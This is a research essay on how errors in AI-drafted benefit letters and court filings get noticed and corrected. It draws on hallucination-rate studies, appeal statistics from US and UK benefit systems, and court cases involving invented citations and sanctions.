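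Nobody has published the equivalent totals for the Home Office's flawed summaries. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that it is unknown how the 9% were distributed by nationality, language and case complexity. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test fully for differences between groups.

### How often models make each kind of error

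The most widely quoted error rates for legal AI are out of date. Williams cites studies of earlier models in which general-purpose chatbots answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations.

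Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. Around 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented. The rate fell to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify. These rates aren't comparable to the 58% error rate from older studies, because those studies counted wrong answers to questions and Liu and colleagues counted bad citations.

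Liu and colleagues also counted only the most obvious fabrications, in which the case didn't exist or the citation belonged to a case with another name. A real case cited for something it doesn't say passed as correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers this less obvious error as well. The researchers asked 15 models questions about Colombian law, without letting them search for anything, and used GPT-5.4 to classify 5,140 citations of statutes and other legal norms in the answers to 350 questions. Only 53.2% were correct. Another 45.2% pointed to a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a norm that didn't exist. A legal expert and two students checked a subset by hand and agreed with 91% of GPT-5.4's verdicts on bad citations.

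So for every invented norm there were about 28 real ones that the models had cited wrongly. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of errors by legal AI, gives an example of each error. A model may cite article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles, or cite article 1062 as the rule on a couple's joint debts when it covers their joint property. Anyone with a copy of the code can catch the first error by checking the number of the last article, but to catch the second they have to look up article 1062 and understand it.

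The Colombian results are discouraging for government work because the models' written answers were least accurate in administrative law. How directly an answer addressed the question had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether it was right, so good writing was little help in telling which answers to trust. The models also did badly on recent law. Four of the ten hardest written questions asked for the exact article of a single statute from 2022, and a model needs that kind of knowledge to avoid applying a repealed savings limit.

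Giving the model the current regulations and the applicant's file should prevent some of these mistakes, but it won't prevent all of them, because models also misstate documents they are given, as *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) notes. Models can also miss such errors in someone else's summary. In an example from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean model accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court had upheld a lower court's reasoning, when the Court had actually rejected that reasoning and sent the case back. The parties to that case would spot the mistake immediately, but if an official later relied on the summary to decide another person's claim, that person would have no reason to suspect it.

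These are error rates for legal questions and court documents. The Home Office's 9% is closer to everyday government casework, but it combines inaccurate and incomplete summaries, so it doesn't show how many of the errors an applicant could have seen.

### How well readers catch the errors

A tenant who doesn't trust her letter might take it to a charity that helps people with benefits. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from such organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were right.

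The caseworkers were poor at noticing wrong suggestions. On the 35 questions where some of them saw one, unaided caseworkers were right 38% of the time, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. Accuracy fell most, by about two-thirds, on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy.

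Even the least accurate versions of the chatbot, with 53% to 73% of suggestions right, raised the caseworkers' average score by 8 points, because the questions were hard and the control group got only 49% right. The caseworkers were also choosing answers rather than checking a finished letter for mistakes, and they might be more suspicious if a client had complained. But the result on easy questions is worrying, because it shows that people who know the right answer may give it up when a confident text contradicts them.

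Much less is known about people without training. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants had come across hallucinations, and more than half of those said they recognised them by the poor content. Another 14% were not sure whether they had come across any. Such a survey can count only the errors that people noticed, and nothing in a well-written letter would show them that the savings limit it applied had been repealed. Readers also cannot rely on recognising AI-written text and reading it more carefully, since the 1,054 participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) could not distinguish AI-written news from human-written news.

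Williams found no research on whether people who represent themselves in court can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing. He also noted that existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how likely anyone is to catch them. An experiment could fill part of this gap by planting errors, like the six in the tenant's letter, in letters to benefit claimants about their own cases and recording which errors they question.

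The tenant could ask a chatbot to check the letter. Liu and colleagues tested a similar task. They planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and gave models search tools to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of all the errors and 83.2% of those that misrepresented a case. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, so someone who complained about every flag would raise many false alarms. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8, was right about 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors.

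A chatbot that answers from memory may repeat the mistake. On the Colombian study's multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among all 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. If the housing office's model uses the old savings limit, the tenant's chatbot may use it too.

### Do better models leave harder errors?

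As models improve, they may make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be hard to see. The evidence that they make fewer errors is mixed. In the Colombian study, 90.3% of GPT-5.4's citations were correct, against 23.1% for the weakest model, Nvidia's Nemotron 49B. But newer models are not always better, since invented citations rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these two experiments, and current error rates may be lower.

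The Colombian figures give some support to the second half. Of the citations by Nemotron, the weakest model, 76.9% were bad, including 4.9% that were to norms that did not exist. The rest of its bad citations, about 94% of them, were to real norms cited wrongly, which is harder to see. For all 15 models together, the figure was about 97%. The difference is small because these errors were already the great majority of Nemotron's bad citations. They were also much rarer in GPT-5.4, at most 9.7% of all its citations, compared with 72% for Nemotron. Someone who receives a letter is better off with the better model, even if she is less likely to spot the mistakes that remain.

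But the tenant loses a warning when a model stops making absurd errors, because those errors are a sign that nobody checked the draft. If she sees that the office has her working hours wrong, she may read the rest of the letter more suspiciously and ask about the savings limit. Once a model gets all the familiar facts right, she has less reason to question the others.

The change would also mislead a supervisor who judged the drafting by the number of complaints. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors, half of them easy to see, and people notice 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the rest. They notice 35 errors. A newer model makes 20 errors, only 4 of them easy to see, and at the same rates people notice 4. If everyone who notices an error complains, valid complaints fall by almost 90%, while errors fall by 80%. The share of errors that draw a complaint drops from 35% to 20%, so a supervisor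 who sees only the complaints will overestimate the improvement.

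## Do people who are wronged complain?

A tenant who spots the wrong working hours in her letter still has to challenge the decision. She must find out how, gather her payslips, meet a deadline and live on the lower amount while she waits for an answer. Most people who receive an unfavourable decision don't challenge it, though the share who do ranges from about three in a thousand in one large American system to half in another.

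### How often people appeal

Private insurers make the decisions in two of the systems compared below. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans that Americans buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers plans that insurers run for people in Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled Americans. These plans often require prior authorisation, which is approval before treatment.

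Government agencies decide the other two kinds of claim. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a disability or long illness, and the Department for Work and Pensions reports its outcomes in *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). US disability insurance supports people who can no longer work, and the Social Security Administration reports on it in the *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024*. In both systems, claimants normally have to ask for a reconsideration before they can have a hearing.

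| System | Decisions counted | Share challenged | Share of challenges that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| US marketplace plans, 2024 | 85 million denied in-network claims | 0.3% | About a third |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million full or partial denials | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| PIP, decisions from 2021 to 2025 | 3.6 million first decisions, including awards | 20% reconsideration, 7% appeal | 16% at reconsideration, 65% at a hearing |
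| US disability insurance, 2020 applicants | 831,435 refusals on medical grounds | 51% reconsideration, 33% hearing or above | 12.9% at reconsideration, 53.1% at hearing or above |

The 0.3% appeal rate makes marketplace patients look more passive than they are. Those claims are bills for treatment already given, and the denials include duplicates and forms with missing information. If a hospital submits a new claim and the insurer pays it, the original still counts as denied. Counting people instead of claims gives a higher figure. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance filed a formal appeal.

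The PIP rates also look low, partly because 54% of the decisions were awards. If all the requests for reconsideration had come from people who got nothing, about 43% of that group would have asked. The real figure is lower, because some people with an award also challenge its size. It may still rise a little, because people could still challenge the most recent decisions when the count ended.

None of these figures separates out decisions that AI helped to make. KFF notes that insurers already process claims with proprietary automated systems that the public knows little about. In January 2026 the US government began WISeR, a six-state pilot of AI in prior authorisation for traditional Medicare, the part of the programme that the government runs itself. The appeal figures all predate the pilot. They show how people respond to refusals in general, and an AI-drafted refusal comes with the same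 forms and deadlines as any other.

### Why a high success rate says little about the rest

When few people appeal, the share of all refusals that are wrong can be very different from the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose an office refuses 100,000 claims, 1% of the claimants appeal, and 80% of them win before an appeals body that never makes a mistake. The appeals body has found 800 wrong refusals and 200 correct ones, but nobody has examined the other 99,000. The office's error rate could be anywhere from 0.8%, if all of those are correct, to 99.8%, if they are all wrong.

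The answer depends on how people select themselves. Let k be the number of times more likely a wrongly refused person is to appeal than a correctly refused one. Among the appeals, wrong refusals outnumber correct ones by 4 to 1. Self-selection has multiplied that ratio by k, so among all refusals

wrong refusals ÷ correct refusals = 4/k.

| k | Share of all refusals that are wrong | Share of wrong refusals that people appeal |
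|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 10 | 29% | 3% |
| 100 | 4% | 21% |

The same published statistics could come from a disastrous office, if being wronged makes no difference to whether people appeal, or from a fairly good one, if it makes them a hundred times as likely to appeal. In the second case, complaints catch a fifth of the office's wrong refusals. Telling the two cases apart would require someone to examine a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

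In traditional Medicare, for example, refusals of medical equipment and supplies look less reliable than refusals of non-emergency ambulance transport by one measure and more reliable by another. According to KFF, 63.9% of equipment appeals succeeded in 2022, compared with 26.3% of ambulance appeals. But only 1.5% of equipment refusals led to an appeal, against 19.6% of ambulance refusals, so appeals overturned about 1% of all equipment refusals and 5% of all ambulance refusals. Neither measure shows which service had more wrong refusals.

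The equipment figures fit the idea that where few people appeal, only those with the strongest cases bother, so more of them win. The differences between Medicare Advantage insurers don't always fit it. Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and also the lowest success rate, 51.0%.

The uncertainty shrinks when most people appeal. SSA's *Single-Year Tables Consistent With the 2025 SSI Annual Report* (2025) covers Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a US benefit for people with very little money. Of the disabled adults who applied in 2020 and were refused again at reconsideration, 72.9% appealed further, and 37.9% of the appeals decided so far have succeeded. If everyone had appealed, at least 26% of these second refusals would have been overturned, even if all the pending appeals fail and everyone who didn't appeal would have lost. If both groups would have won, the figure is 57%. That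 range is still wide, but much narrower than 0.8% to 99.8%.

A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence then available. KFF points out that a request for treatment may have lacked the required documents. Nick Ortiz Law, a firm that represents disability claimants, says claimants can testify and offer new medical evidence at a hearing, whereas a reconsideration mostly reviews the same file. A claimant's health may also have worsened since the first decision. In July 2021, the share of PIP reconsiderations that changed an award jumped, mainly because the department had automatically refused people who missed the deadline for returning a form, and many of them then asked it to look again. The department had changed that deadline, so the jump is weak evidence of how well officials had judged anyone's disability.

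### What keeps people silent

Some people don't know that they can appeal. In the 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a dispute with their insurer to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Among marketplace enrollees, 34% did. Yet ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Marketplace patients who had already appealed to their insurer and lost presumably knew more about the process than most, and they took only about 4% of those cases to an outside reviewer. (Some could not have done so, because outside review covers only certain types of claim.)

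It is harder to say how much unclear letters contribute. KFF reports that the most common reason marketplace insurers gave the government for denying a claim was "other", at 36%. If patients' letters were just as vague, few patients could have worked out what to dispute, but the letters may well have been more specific than the government's form.

Having to appeal twice discourages people too. After a PIP reconsideration, which usually leaves the award unchanged, only 34% of claimants went on to appeal. Claimants won 65% of the cases that a tribunal decided, and the department conceded 19% of appeals before the hearing. Someone who treats the first "no" as an expert verdict on her case may be giving up too early. But for the reason given above, it doesn't follow that 65% of the people who gave up would have won.

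US disability claimants appeal more often than marketplace patients. They have 60 days to challenge each refusal, according to Nick Ortiz Law, and about half of those refused on medical grounds in the 2020 group reached a reconsideration. Roughly three-quarters of the people refused again then received a decision at a hearing or above. Across both stages, appeals reversed about 24% of the original refusals, compared with 9% in Medicare Advantage. The money at stake probably explains much of the difference in how often people appeal, since a disability claimant may be seeking years of monthly income and a marketplace patient the payment of one bill.

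Waiting is also a burden, especially for someone with no other income. The median PIP reconsideration took about six weeks in April 2026. A minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) put unfinished reconsiderations that October at 71,000 for PIP and 88,500 for Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes. At the tribunals that hear appeals, unfinished social security and child support cases rose by 63% in the year to June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). New appeals rose by 55% over the same year, so longer queues had not stopped more people from appealing.

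A disability claimant may also be too ill to challenge a decision. Psychiatric disorders were the main condition in 40% of PIP assessments over the past five years, and a person with severe depression may find it harder than others would to fill in a form and make a phone call. Other people may stay quiet because they already receive some benefit and fear losing it if their case is looked at again. That fear has some basis, since 22% of the department's planned reviews of existing awards reduced or ended them. Those reviews are not appeals, however, and the official totals don't show how many people kept silent for either reason.

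In 2019 the department began contacting PIP claimants, where appropriate, to collect more evidence during a reconsideration. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% that January to 39% in December. Other changes that year might explain part of the rise. If the department had contacted a randomly chosen half of the claimants, comparing their results with the other half's would have measured the effect. Even so, the rise suggests that many people who complain leave out the evidence that would win their case. A housing office that only waited for documents would fail to recognise some of the valid complaints it received.

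Lawyers and other representatives can supply that evidence. SSA's *Representative Rates by Adjudicative Level* (2025) reports that claimants had a representative in 29% of initial US disability decisions, 72% of reconsiderations and 77% of hearings in fiscal year 2025. For every 100 initial decisions with a representative, there were 64 reconsiderations with one. The figure for those without a representative was only 10.

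That sixfold gap greatly exaggerates how much representatives raise appeal rates. Many people look for a representative only after a refusal, so they move from the unrepresented to the represented group between the two stages. Representatives also usually take their fee from the back payments of claimants who win, which gives them a reason to choose strong cases. The figures show that the people who appeal are not a cross-section of the people refused, but we can't tell from them how many more would appeal if everyone had help.

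Poorer claimants are also less likely to have help at hearings, where 64% of people claiming only SSI had a representative, compared with 82% of those claiming only disability insurance. Still, nearly three-quarters of the SSI applicants in the 2020 group who were refused at reconsideration appealed. This suggests that poor people can still complain when the benefit is valuable and some help is available.

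### Individuals and organisations

An organisation can spread the expense of finding an error over many cases. Suppose a housing office's model leaves the exception for carers out of 1,000 letters, and each family loses $300 a year. A lawyer would need ten hours, at $200 an hour, to find the exception and write the argument. No family would sensibly spend $2,000 to recover $300. A carers' charity could spend the $2,000 once and give every family the same argument, with $300,000 a year at stake.

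This makes organisations well suited to the errors that a language model repeats. But the charity first has to discover the pattern, and each family sees only its own letter. A charity that advises 50 of the families may notice, while one that meets a single family will probably think the caseworker slipped up. Organisations have less of an advantage with isolated mistakes, such as an error in one tenant's working hours, because the argument helps no one else. The tenant then has to decide whether complaining is worth the trouble.

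A business may also appeal for its own reasons and help an individual by doing so. The ambulance refusals in traditional Medicare concerned repeated, scheduled trips, so one refusal could deprive an ambulance company of many fares. This may partly explain why so many of the refusals led to appeals. Kaiser's very low appeal rate may have a related cause. Kaiser runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, so a doctor who fought a refusal would be challenging a close partner. CVS had the highest appeal rate of any insurer, at 19.9% of denials.

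Claimants normally keep quiet about errors in their favour, but unemployment benefits are unusual because an organisation can have a reason to report such errors. A US employer may pay more unemployment tax if its former workers draw benefits, so it may challenge an award it thinks is wrong. The State of Oregon's *Benefit Appeals* (2026) lists 1,403 first-level appeal decisions in February 2026. Claimants brought 1,255 of these appeals and won 34%, while employers brought 148 and won 40%. With so few employer appeals, the difference in win rates could be due to chance.

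Oregon's totals don't show whether claimants are more willing to appeal than employers, because they don't show how many decisions went against each side. If officials refused far more claims than they wrongly paid, claimants would have had more decisions to appeal. The 148 cases show that complaints can cover both kinds of error when the law gives someone on each side a right to appeal. When a housing office overlooks a tenant's lodger, there is no opposing party with that right.

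Complaints are therefore most likely to expose errors that cost someone a lot of money, recur across the clients of one organisation, or affect a person who has a representative. A small mistake in a letter to someone who is ill and alone is likely to go uncorrected, even if she notices it.

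## How are invented citations in court documents caught?

Complaints should work better in court than almost anywhere else. Each side usually has a lawyer who is paid to find weaknesses in the other side's documents. The judge also reads those documents and can act on what she finds. Anyone with access to a good legal database can check within minutes whether a cited case exists. If all these readers miss an invented citation, a tenant reading a letter on her own has little chance of finding one.

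Most of the known errors are in briefs, the written arguments that lawyers and litigants file. A judge who trusts a brief may copy its errors into an official decision, as trial judges in Georgia and California did.

### What the Charlotin database counts

*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, had listed 2,334 cases like *Mata* from around the world by 23 November 2026. He finds them through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts details from court documents.

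Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a case only if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or at least implied, that somebody had relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though the list includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The total therefore counts errors that a judge knew about and chose to write about. Many of those judges only issued a warning.

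Most of the filers are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 1,492 American cases. People representing themselves had filed the documents in 885 of them (59%), and lawyers were involved in 587. Pfefferkorn's earlier *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases decided up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were lawyers practising alone. Large firms may use AI just as much but have junior staff who check the citations before anyone else sees them. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

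The number of cases a researcher finds also depends on what counts as a case. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker, which covers the whole UK and includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, had reached 100 by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

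The number of cases Charlotin logs rose steeply through 2025 but has begun to fall. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had found 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the quarter, though he will probably find more later. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

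### Who finds the invented cases?

The database does not record who noticed each error, and nobody seems to have published a count. Pfefferkorn's sample includes both errors that opposing lawyers identified and errors that courts found themselves, but she did not count them separately.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the opposing lawyers caught the invented citations. A homeless man's lawyers took a London council to the High Court over its failure to house him, and cited five cases that did not exist. The council's lawyers could not find the cases and asked for copies, but his lawyers dismissed the request. The judge ordered the man's barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. A higher panel of judges later referred the lawyers to their regulators. The barrister denied using AI.

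NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which an opponent also raised the alarm. The bank's side discovered that the borrower's lawyer had cited six nonexistent cases. He called them citation or formatting errors and cited more nonexistent cases. In his reply brief, he admitted "a serious error" but included further inventions. The total reached 23, even though everyone involved knew what to look for once the first six were caught.

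In two American appeals of June 2026, the judges found errors that the opposing lawyers had missed. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes both. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, roughly half of the cases in a brief either did not exist or came from a different court than the brief claimed. The judges fined the lawyer $5,000 and asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a woman who had tripped on a loose brick sued a landowner and the city. While preparing for the hearing, the judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in her lawyer's brief and ten others that he had misrepresented. Neither opposing lawyer had reported them. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but concentrated on the part about the city.

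The expense of checking an opponent's citations is a poor excuse for not doing it, but it makes the omission understandable. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes five minutes to look up, checking them all takes two and a half hours, or $750 at $300 an hour. If one brief in 50 contains an invented case, a lawyer who checks every brief she receives will spend an average of $37,500 for each one she catches. She may well look up the cases anyway, because she has to answer the arguments. But a lawyer who expects to win without doing so, or whose client wants to keep the bill down, has a reason to skip some of them.

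Some courts now award money to lawyers who catch invented citations. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a firm in Illinois and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered their fake citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York awarded nearly $39,000 to lawyers who had uncovered AI-generated citations. Such awards cover the hours a lawyer spent contesting the bad filing, but not the hours spent checking other briefs and finding nothing wrong.

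Other judges have pressed lawyers to check their opponents' filings, though lawyers have no general duty to do so. In a Minnesota order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judge criticised a lawyer for missing his opponent's fake citations and wrote that the court should not be "the last line of defense". An *ABA Journal* article that Currier quotes on an ethics blog mentions at least two cases in which judges refused legal fees or other relief to lawyers who had not reported such errors.

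Recording who noticed each error would do more than settle an argument about diligence. It could also help estimate how many errors everybody missed. Suppose a court's clerks checked a batch of briefs without seeing the opponents' replies. The opponents flag 60 briefs with invented cases, the clerks flag 50, and 30 briefs are on both lists. The clerks have then caught half of the opponents' 60, which suggests that they catch about half of all such briefs. If so, the batch contains about

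60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

briefs with invented cases. Together the two groups found 80, so both missed about 20. The true number would probably be higher, because both groups are likely to catch the most glaring fakes, which makes the lists overlap more than chance would.

### Errors in judges' own orders

An invented case does the most damage when a judge relies on it. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order for them to sign, which puts the judge in much the same position as a caseworker with a machine-written letter. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a woman in Georgia asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, and the judge refused in an order that cited two fictitious cases. Her former husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order. The woman pointed out the fictitious cases on appeal. The Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new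 hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could impose. The lawyer's appeal brief had cited more invented cases, including one to support a request for legal fees.

A similar case in California had a different result. According to Reason's *AI in Court*, an appeals court upheld a trial court's order that cited invented cases. The winning side had introduced them, and the losing side's lawyer had missed the error. Upholding such an order is not necessarily unjust, since it can be right for other reasons. But the contrast shows how much a litigant may depend on a lawyer to check the citations.

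In 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research and the resulting order contained invented quotations (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out*, 2025). The order from Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. In a letter quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he explained that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity as a "drafting assistant" to summarise public information from the case file. The court published the draft before anyone had checked it.

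Particle News' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders, Pledge New Safeguards* reports that lawyers flagged mistakes in the orders and the judges then withdrew them. The errors included misquoted state law, people who had nothing to do with the case, and made-up quotations attributed to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. A lawyer who represents the supposed speaker can easily spot a made-up quotation.

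That October, Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges to ask whether they had used AI. Their answers made the cause public. Neals adopted a written ban on AI and added several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of each draft, with printed copies of every cited case attached. These changes apply to future orders, so somebody would have to check the judges' earlier orders to learn whether they contained similar errors.

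Grassley also asked the judges to restore the original orders to the public record, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The request was sensible because removing a faulty order makes the error harder for others to study, even though replacing it helps the parties.

The office that administers the federal courts had issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025, the month of Wingate's order. The guidance allows judges to use AI but advises them not to delegate core judicial functions to it and to verify whatever it produces. The public knows this mainly from the office's letter to Grassley. The courts declined to share the guidance itself with Bloomberg Law, according to its article *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. In the same article, Judge Allison Goddard, who uses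 AI for tasks including first drafts of orders, warned that student assistants who learned to write with AI may assume they can use it at work, and that some judges don't realise this.

Prosecutors and police have made similar mistakes. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search produced an AI answer. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a guest post on a politics blog. Bot Mutiny describes an assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim statement that would secure "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. A defence lawyer can't check a description of a mother's distress by looking it up, as she could a citation.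 The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence.

### Do sanctions deter?

Penalties are usually modest. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) searched the outcomes of 719 cases in Charlotin's database and found warnings in about 28% and fines in about 19%. Most of the American fines were below $5,000. In Vaquill's later count, 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers had a recorded payment, with a median of $3,000, and 116 led to a professional sanction. The largest payment was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The payment figures combine fines with awards of legal fees.

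A median of $3,000 looks small next to the value of the time a careless lawyer saves. In the same hypothetical example as before, a lawyer saves $37,500 worth of time by filing 50 AI-drafted briefs without checking them, and one brief contains an invented case. If the chance that someone catches it is one half, her expected payment is $1,500. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, t × v is far too low, and the penalty t would have to be $75,000 to match the saving. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention.

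Besides money, a lawyer may lose her client, her reputation or her licence. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. That same month a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case that Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court* uses as a warning to both sides. A public order naming them is probably worse than the fine for many lawyers.

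The outcome also depends on what a lawyer does once the error comes to light. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that the seriousness of the original error remained central, with nearly all of the gravest errors leading to serious consequences. But these were much less common for lawyers who promptly admitted the error, and more common for those who misled the court or blamed someone else. Lawyers who own up may also have made smaller mistakes, so candour may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern gives a lawyer who discovers her own error a reason to report it before her opponent does. A housing office that corrects its own letters rarely has such a reason.

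Sanctions and warnings do not always stop lawyers from citing invented cases. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite another invented case, then cited more at the end of the next sentence. In a libel suit against the businessman Mike Lindell, a judge wrote that earlier sanctions had had "little, if any, remedial impact". Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case each, including one with four cases in 30 days. But such examples can make sanctions look less effective than they are. Someone who files four bad briefs in a month may have written them all before the first judge responded, and lawyers who start checking their citations because of a fine do not appear in the database again.

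The overall numbers don't settle the question either. American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, while courts imposed more and larger penalties. Liu and colleagues, who tested how well AI can detect such errors, concluded that sanctions come too late and too unevenly to fix the problem. Since then, Charlotin's quarterly totals have fallen. Penalties or better models could explain the drop, or judges may have stopped writing about each incident.

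Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is a rough test of whether the threat of professional discipline works, because that threat applies only to lawyers, whereas better models should help both groups. If the threat worked well, the share of cases involving lawyers should have dropped. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn's download contained 160 American cases involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers, so lawyers accounted for 42%. Their share was almost the same, about 40%, among the cases that Charlotin added over the following year. Sanctions may still have had an effect that was hidden because lawyers' use of AI grew faster than other people's.

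### Federal rules on AI have stalled

American court rules already make the person who signs a filing responsible for it. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered also requiring filers to certify how they had used AI, but decided against it.

Proposed Rule 707, the best-known federal proposal on AI, concerns evidence and would not address invented citations. If a party offered a machine's output in place of an expert's opinion, the court would apply its reliability test for human experts. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* traces the proposal's progress. The committee that oversees federal court rules approved the draft for public comment in June 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. In June 2026 the committee sent it back for further study. Any version of the rule is at least three years from taking effect, according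 to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

The judges' advisers have meanwhile surveyed nearly 1,000 judges (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*) and scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the courts need AI evidence rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of worries about the burden on lawyers, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. A separate 24-member task force has produced 30 recommendations on the courts' own use of AI and may publish more over the next year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

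States have moved faster on citations. California requires its courts to adopt AI policies that address invented output, and its bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, as *Commit or Abstain?* notes. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations and quotations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes another state's rule requiring filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". These rules make it harder to plead ignorance, but someone still has to look up the cases to catch invented citations.

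### What the count leaves out

Charlotin's count of 2,334 cases is a minimum, because nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed. Some were in cases that settled before a judge read the brief. Others may have reached a judge who ignored the bad citation and decided the case on other grounds. Charlotin also told Robert that his coverage is strongest in the United States because court records are more accessible there. A missed fake doesn't always change the result. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

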